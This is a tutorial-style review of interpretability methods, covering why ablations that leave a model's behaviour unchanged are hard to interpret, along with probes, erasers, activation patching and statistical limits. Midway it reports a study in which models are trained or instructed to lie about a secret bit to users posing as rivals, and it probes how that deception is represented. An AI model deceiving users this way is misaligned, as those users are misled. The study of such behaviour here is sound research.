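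The two groups disagree more about the label than about location. Wu and colleagues ran the experiment themselves and also concluded that the MLP holds hardly any information about the order of the names and that the residual stream after layer 8 holds a lot. The groups mainly dispute whether a researcher with a sensible measure would be misled.

The problem is less serious for the researcher's own ablations, because she edits the residual stream. GPT-2 small's MLP has 3,072 hidden numbers but writes only 768 to the stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues found no such dimensions in the residual stream after layer 8, and recommend looking for directions there. Mean projection also helps, because the singular and plural averages don't differ along a dormant direction, so their difference doesn't include it.

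### Why success at a site does not locate a concept

Hase and colleagues found that activation results don't predict where to edit a fact. At layer 6 of GPT-J, facts with stronger activation results were even slightly harder to rewrite, with a correlation of −0.13. Their main editing method, ROME, makes a small change to one layer's MLP weights, and it scored above 96% of the maximum at every layer they tried except the last. This raises doubt about checking a claim about location by changing the model there and seeing whether its behaviour changes, as many studies do.

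This test may have been too easy, because if edits succeed nearly everywhere, the activation results have little variation to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, but the activation results never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. They helped most with a task designed to resemble the original measurement, in which the edited model had to give the right answer even though noise hid the subject.

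Hase and colleagues think the activation results show where a fact's information is during normal processing, while editing shows where a change can override it. They do not conclude that the activation results are wrong, and they suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, that ROME can work by opening a dormant pathway. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they could closely imitate ROME's edits by changing activations along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edits almost completely stopped working. So an edit of this kind can succeed in a layer that has nothing to do with the fact.

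*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) shows that the strength of an edit can affect the conclusion. It tested a claim that certain attention heads are responsible for truthfulness. With a simple edit, changing those heads had a very different effect from changing 16 randomly chosen ones. With the best edit found for each set, changing the random heads was often just as effective. The success of an edit at the chosen heads was therefore no evidence that truthfulness is located there.

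Ablation is less exposed to this criticism. Adding information can work at any site that influences the answer, even if the model normally has nothing relevant there. Deleting a concept should have no effect where the concept is absent, as long as the deletion doesn't create a new signal. Researchers should still use the same control, repeating the deletion at other tokens and layers with an eraser fitted to each. Deleting random directions at "fence" tests whether number matters there, but testing whether "fence" after layer 20 is special requires a comparison with other sites.

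### How to word a positive result

To claim that a particular layer adds a concept, a researcher needs measurements from before and after that layer. Wu and colleagues took these for the order of the names in GPT-2 small, by counting how often replacing a trained direction changed the answer as predicted. The rate was about 11% just before layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention and 69% just after the layer. This supports the claim that attention in layer 8 adds most of the information at the last token. It doesn't support a claim about any single attention head, because the rate for each head alone was about 0%.

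For the researcher's example, each result justifies a different claim:

| Result | Wording it justifies |
|---|---|
| Deletion at "fence" after layer 20 hurts, with no control | "This edit disrupts the model." |
| It hurts much more than random deletions of the same size | "The model's choice of verb depends on this direction at 'fence' after layer 20." |
| It also weakens other behaviours that need number, such as choosing "themselves" | "The model uses the subject's number from 'fence' after layer 20." |
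| Deletion at every layer hurts, and random deletion does not | "The model needs this direction somewhere." |
| One layer in a single-direction sweep has the largest drop | "Losing this one direction does the most damage after this layer." |
| Deletion at "fence" starts to hurt after layer 15, just as deletion at "kids" stops hurting | "The plural reaches 'fence' at about layer 15." |
| Adding the direction at a site changes the answer | "Later layers can respond to this direction from this site." |

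## What to conclude when every variant fails

Suppose the researcher deletes the plural at "fence" in three ways: after layer 15 alone, after each of layers 1 to 15, and after each of layers 16 to 32. The model writes "are" every time. Because three failures look more convincing than one, she may conclude that the model stores the plural somewhere else.

But the three tests share most of their weaknesses. They edit the same token, usually along the same direction and with the same kind of eraser. Say there is a 30% chance that her eraser leaves a usable copy of the plural. Because the tests share one eraser, this would spoil all three in 30% of cases, rather than the 2.7% (0.3³) we would expect if the risks were independent. After the first null result, the other two are almost no evidence against this explanation.

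All three variants can also fail with a perfect eraser, even if the model takes the plural only from "fence". Suppose layer 10 copies the plural there, and layer 12 uses it to write a preference for "are" along another direction. Layers 20 and 22 then repeat these two steps, and the preference written by either layer 12 or layer 22 is enough for the right answer.

| Plural deleted at "fence" | Layer 12 writes the preference | Layer 22 writes the preference | Model writes "are" |
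|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 15 only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After each of layers 1–15 | No | Yes | Yes |
| After each of layers 16–32 | Yes | No | Yes |
| After every layer | No | No | Not reliably |

An all-layer ablation reveals the dependence, and so does a first-$n$ ablation that reaches layer 20, which is a good reason to try many values of $n$.

The last-n result is also limited. The final edit comes just before the prediction, so if the model still writes "are", the edited vector must still favour "are". The information was therefore at "fence" by the end in a form that the eraser did not remove, either as the plural or as a preference for "are" that the model had already computed.

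### Eight explanations for a null result

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The eraser left a copy at the site | Train a new probe on the ablated activations | The new probe beats chance |
| The direction came from other tokens, layers or kinds of sentence | Fit an eraser at this site and compare it with the old one | Only the eraser fitted here changes the answer |
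| The model encodes the concept nonlinearly | Train a nonlinear probe on the ablated activations | It beats chance where a linear probe does not |
| The concept is at another token | Delete it at more positions | The answer changes once the deletion covers a particular token |
| Later layers restored the concept | Probe every layer after the last edited one | The concept returns, and blocking its return changes the answer |
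| Several sites hold copies, and one is enough | Delete the concept at these sites jointly | The joint deletion changes the answer, but no single deletion does |
| The behaviour does not need the concept | Repeat the deletion on a behaviour that does | Only the other behaviour changes |
| The measure is too blunt | Record the logit difference instead of the chosen word | The preference shrinks but the word stays the same |

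Several of these explanations can be true at once. An eraser may leave a copy of the concept at "fence" while "near" also holds a copy, so fixing the eraser alone would still produce a null result.

### Replacing the whole activation

As a control that quickly narrows the list, the researcher uses activation patching to replace the whole vector at "fence" after layer 15 with the one from "The kid near the fence". Like an attention cut, this swap needs no eraser.

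If the model now writes "is", the vector at that site carries something that decides the verb. If it still writes "are", that vector does not decide the answer alone, and she should look at other tokens or later layers. Combining the swap with the refit check gives a more specific diagnosis:

| Whole-vector swap | New probe after the deletion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the answer | Beats chance | The eraser missed a copy that the model uses |
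| Changes the answer | At chance | The site still holds a nonlinear form, or other sites filled the gap |
| Does not change the answer | Either | Other tokens still supply the plural to later layers |

Deletion leaves a gap that other sites can fill, while a swap gives the site the wrong value. If "near" has a spare copy of the plural, a later layer may use it to replace what is missing, but a strong "singular" signal swapped in at "fence" could outweigh that copy. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that patching and ablation can disagree at the same site, and gives an example from a trained network in which patching the output of the first layer's MLP was enough by itself to produce the other answer, with a median recovery of 104%.

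The swap is less informative near the end of the network. Jiang tested it on Mamba-130M, using pairs of sequences with different correct answers. Replacing the vector at the answer position after the second-to-last layer recovered 97.5% of the difference in the correct answer's score on Parity and 98.4% on the bracket task. Deleting the probe's direction there, or up to 32 of the directions along which the activations vary most, had barely reduced performance. So the vector held nearly all the information needed for the answer, and the narrow deletions had not removed it.

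Recovery after the last layer was exactly 100%, as it had to be, because only a normalising step and the output step follow. A successful swap that late shows that the answer is present at the site, but the model may have worked it out much earlier. The researcher should therefore repeat the swap after every layer and note where it first changes the verb.

The whole vector carries much more than number, so she also needs a control. "The dogs near the fence" changes the noun but not its number, so the model should still write "are" after a swap from that sentence.

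If swapping "fence" alone does nothing, a researcher can swap more tokens. Swapping all five after layer 15 is equivalent to running the other sentence from that point on, so the verb has to change by the time she has swapped them all.

### When the swap works and the deletion cannot be interpreted

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used both methods on models that play a game of deception. The instructions give the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The model should report it truthfully to a user who claims to be an ally and report the opposite to one who claims to be a rival. Jayabahu used rewards to train some models to do this and only instructed others.

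Jayabahu tried to delete the secret bit at the last token of the prompt in a reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. Deleting one probe direction did not change the model's answers to allies, but a new probe could still recover the bit perfectly. Jayabahu then used INLP to delete up to eight directions. Because a probe can score above 0.5 by luck on a small sample, Jayabahu also trained probes on shuffled labels and used the 95th percentile of their scores as the upper limit of chance.

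| Directions deleted | New probe, layer 24 | New probe, layer 32 | Limit of chance, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.576 |
| 2 | 0.939 | 0.600 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.913 | 0.591 | 0.576 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.608 | 0.581 |

The model told allies the truth at least 99.8% of the time after each of these eight deletions. But a probe could still partly read the bit every time, so none of the results is evidence that the model doesn't need the bit. Jayabahu had originally chosen a looser limit of 0.600. Two of the deletions at layer 32 just met that limit, one by 0.0004, and would have counted as clean null results.

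At both layers, deleting eight directions left more of the information than deleting four. The result also depended on the amount of training data. Deleting two directions at layer 32 left a score of 0.727 when there were fewer training examples than the vector's 3,584 dimensions, and 0.600 when there were 4,000.

Swapping the whole vector had a much larger effect. Jayabahu took the vector from a conversation with an ally and put it into one with a rival. The swap flipped every answer in one of four model versions and 95.5% to 96% of answers in the other three. But at layer 25, the same swap flipped only 10% and 36% of answers in the two Gemma versions. Even perfect erasure at layer 24 might therefore have had little effect, because later layers could still read the bit from earlier tokens.

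The swap shows that the last token's vector matters in later layers, but not that the model uses the secret bit from there. The two conversations differ in who is asking, so the vector may have carried the user's role or a finished decision to lie. Jayabahu points out that the swap replaces everything in the vector at once. A more specific test would swap vectors between two conversations where the user is an ally but the secret bit differs.

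### When the direction is the wrong one

The same study shows why the most accurate probe may not give the best direction to delete. Jayabahu trained one probe only on conversations with allies, where the true bit always matches the answer the model should give, so the probe could have learned either one. In the final layer of models that always lied to rivals, this probe scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

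But the direction from the more accurate probe had less influence on the answers. Jayabahu added each direction at layer 32 of an instructed Gemma model, at various positive and negative strengths, and counted truthful answers to rivals when the bit was 1. The share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% with the more accurate probe's direction, and from 16% to 93% with the less accurate probe's. If the researcher's training sentences always pair the plural with something else, such as the verb "are", she should fit a second direction on sentences without that pairing and test both.

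A probe can also beat chance without finding anything the model relies on. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ablated directions linked to capitulation, or giving up an answer, in three models. Deleting the directions whose probes scored 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although 0.632 was already significantly better than chance. Deleting the direction whose probe scored 0.778 reduced flipped answers by 4.8 percentage points. The paper suggests that a probe should do much better than statistical significance requires before researchers expect its direction to affect behaviour. That is plausible, but the directions came from different models, so other differences between the models could also explain the pattern.

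Reversing a concept can reveal an influence that deletion misses. Canby and colleagues tried both in BERT's final layer, using the same classifiers. Without edits, BERT chose the right verb form in 98.6% of sentences. For most strengths of the edit, reversing the subject's number made BERT choose the wrong form nearly every time, while deleting the number had a smaller and less consistent effect. One possible reason is that deletion leaves a faint trace of the original number, which can be enough to choose between two words, while reversal overwhelms that trace. As with adding a direction, though, the success of reversal shows only that BERT's output responds to the edited directions.

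The researcher's direction may also be right for a different word, as with the noun and verb erasers in BERT. She can check this by fitting erasers at "kids" and at "fence" and testing each at both tokens.

### Nonlinear encoding and its tests

If a new linear probe performs no better than chance, the concept may still be present in a nonlinear form. The obvious way to test for this is to train a small neural network as a probe, but both success and failure are hard to interpret.

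A nonlinear probe may succeed by computing a concept that the model hasn't yet computed. In another version of Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives the lengths of two queues and a rule, such as "the overflow bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q". The bit depends on which queue is longer and on whether the rule asks for more or fewer. After layers 8 and 16, linear probes read both facts perfectly but scored only 0.442 and 0.530 on the bit itself. A nonlinear probe could combine the two facts and predict the bit before the model had computed it. Its success would show that later layers could still obtain the concept from this site, which is enough to explain a null result, but it wouldn't show that the model had already encoded the concept there.

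A probe's failure to detect the concept is not conclusive either, because each kind of probe can detect only some patterns. Jiang cites earlier work in which an erasure that hid a concept from one nonlinear probe did not hide it from another.

Nonlinear encoding may be more common in early layers. In the layers that Jiang's analysis relied on, a nonlinear probe was at most 0.75 percentage points more accurate than a linear one. In the first layer of the bracket-tracking Mamba network, it was 6 points more accurate. Canby and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear ways of reversing grammatical number in BERT, scoring each by a combination of completeness and selectivity. The nonlinear methods scored higher in layers 1 to 9, and the linear one scored higher in layers 10 to 12.

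Nonlinear edits also do more collateral damage. In BERT's final layer, they scored 0.73 to 0.89 on completeness but only 0.37 to 0.40 on selectivity, where the linear reversal scored 0.72. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that researchers may not be able to tell whether such powerful edits change behaviour through the concept or through the damage. If a nonlinear edit changes the answer after every linear one has failed, researchers still need a control edit of the same size before concluding that the encoding is nonlinear.

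### A rare clean null result

Among the 60 runs in that comparison, Jiang found only one completed erasure that did not lower the network's accuracy. It came from a single training run of the four-layer Mamba network on Parity, the odd-or-even task. INLP stopped after deleting 23 of the 128 directions, and a new probe then scored 0.514, where chance is 0.5.

The network still output the correct parity, even though the deletion came after the last layer. If only normalisation and output follow the deletion, as in Jiang's larger Mamba model, no later layer could restore parity and no other token could supply it. The edited vector itself must therefore have contained parity in some form that the new probe did not detect.

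The normalising step could explain how the model still tells odd counts from even ones after the edit. Suppose the edited vector is (1, 1) or (1, −1) when the count is odd, and (1, 3) or (1, −3) when it is even, with all four equally likely. Both groups have the same average, (1, 0), so an ordinary linear probe learns nothing useful. But scaling each vector to length 1 turns the first number into 0.71 for odd counts and 0.32 for even ones, which a linear output step can distinguish.

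The probe may instead have missed a faint linear signal. Before the erasure, a nonlinear probe was hardly more accurate than a linear one in these Mamba networks (99.96% compared with 99.79%), but that does not show what information remained afterwards. Training a nonlinear probe on the edited vectors would help to find out, as would applying the network's own output weights to them, with and without normalisation.

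The result shows that the rest of the network may still be able to use a concept when a linear probe for it performs at chance, but not that the network solved Parity without representing parity. Jiang also cautions against reading much into the result, because the four runs of this network differed so widely.

### Copies that cover for one another

Spare copies are a problem for any method that removes one thing at a time. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) explains this with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if only one throw is removed, so testing each throw separately suggests that neither matters. The paper concludes that researchers may have to search over sets of components instead of individual ones.

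The number of combinations to search grows quickly. The researcher's grid of 160 sites contains 12,720 pairs and 669,920 groups of three, so starting with a deletion at every position and narrowing it from there takes much less compute.

Even if deleting a concept from several sites at once does damage, it may not be clear whether each site held a copy of the concept or only part of it. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), switching off any one unit of a certain type had almost no effect on a model's prediction loss, while switching off all of them in every layer raised the loss by 0.65 nats. According to the paper, many units could have been doing the same calculation, or each could have contributed a small part of one result. Further analysis suggested that the calculation was mostly duplicated across units in early layers and divided among units in later ones.

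Leaving tokens intact during the narrowing also helps answer this question. If leaving any one token intact is not enough, but leaving several intact is, the information is probably spread across them.

If the copies of a concept lie along the same direction, a researcher can delete them together. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied units that distinguish function words such as "the" from content words. Disabling one of these units changed the prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats. Deleting their shared direction from the first layer's output did 148 times as much damage as deleting a random direction. The paper therefore describes the null results for individual units as "redundancy, not irrelevance".

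### How small an effect the test can detect

As in Case B of the four-layer model, counting changed answers can hide a large effect. If the model's logit for "are" is 5 higher than its logit for "is", then "are" is about 148 times as probable. If the deletion lowers the difference to 1, "are" is still 2.7 times as probable, so the model gives the same answer even though the logit difference has fallen by 80%. Kousar and Zia point to earlier findings that the outcome of an ablation depends on whether researchers measure probability, logit difference or accuracy.

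The number of prompts also limits what she can conclude. Suppose the deletion changes none of 100 answers. If the true rate of change is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no changes is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

Even with no changes in 100 prompts, the true rate of change could be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For $n$ prompts with no changes, the upper limit is approximately $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, deleting one direction changed none of 42 answers, so the true rate could be as high as about 7%. Jayabahu added a direction and saw no change in 1,000 answers, which gives a limit of 0.3%. A researcher needs about 300 prompts with no changes to get the limit below 1%.

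The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If her 100 prompts are variations on five sentences and the model responds the same way to every version of a sentence, she has only five observations, and the true rate could be as high as 45%. Running three kinds of ablation on the same 100 prompts doesn't give her 300 observations. Jayabahu makes a similar point about a test repeated at eight settings on the same conversations, where the 0.3% limit applies to each setting separately, not to all eight together.

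Logit differences allow a tighter limit. Suppose the average loss over 100 independent prompts is 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −0.08 to 0.12. If the normal logit difference is 5, she can rule out an average loss of more than about 2.4% of that. But this limit applies only to the edit she made. If her eraser left the plural intact, even a precise estimate near zero doesn't show whether the model needs the plural.

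A researcher can find out how often the whole procedure misses real effects by testing it on directions that should matter. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) did this for features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many learned components. It deleted each feature and checked whether the model's predictions worsened more for the word associated with that feature than for other words. They did for 45% of 405 features, compared with 0.5% of matched features associated with other words.

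As a control, the paper then deleted directions chosen because the associated word's score was sensitive to them. The procedure detected 90% of these cases in the two layers tested in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-410M, deleting such directions often had the wrong relative effect, so the control could not validate the procedure for that model.

In Pythia-160M, 40% of the autoencoder's features passed the test. If the test misses one real effect in ten, about 44% of features have the expected effect, and most of the null results are probably correct. The 44% estimate may be too low, because ordinary features probably have weaker effects than directions chosen for their influence. In Pythia-410M, a null result is much weaker evidence that a feature lacks the expected effect. The choice of test also mattered, as 65% of features had the expected effect when activated where they were normally inactive.

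### When "stored elsewhere" is a real explanation

After checking the eraser and the measure, the researcher may still suspect that the model stores the plural somewhere else. That hypothesis is reasonable if it predicts which further edit will change the answer.

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, for example, deleting a single direction had no effect. Other directions at the same site might have carried the missing information. If so, deleting more directions there should do damage, and deleting ten left only 6 of the 42 answers intact. Deleting the directions for ten random words left between 87% and 97% of answers intact across the models tested, so the number of deleted directions can't explain the damage. If the wider deletion had also had no effect, that would have counted against the hypothesis.

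Saying that a concept is "stored elsewhere" explains nothing if the researcher can explain away any result with it. With 160 sites, she can respond to each null result by choosing another. If she tests them all at the usual 5% significance level, about eight will seem to matter even if none does. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable, reproducible claims. For this claim, that means naming the site before testing it and confirming any effect on new prompts.

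The search also ends if she has deleted the plural at all five positions after layer 15 and the answer is still right, because there are no other tokens to try. She then has to question whether the deletion removed the plural, or whether the behaviour needs the plural at all. The search reached this point even sooner in Jiang's Parity network, because no layer followed the deletion.

Finding a site where deletion works doesn't prove that the concept is stored only there. Henry's best single-site ablations suppressed concepts only partly. Henry uses the ablations only to check that the method had found the right direction, and explicitly makes no claim about where a concept is "really" located.

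The researcher might hypothesize that later layers read the plural from "kids" when it is missing at "fence". If so, deleting the plural at both tokens after layer 15 should greatly reduce the preference for "are", while deleting it at "fence" and the second "the" should not. If neither deletion has any effect, and new probes confirm that the plural is gone from the edited tokens, "kids" can't be the only backup. She can propose "near" as another backup, but she has to test that too before she uses it to explain the null result.
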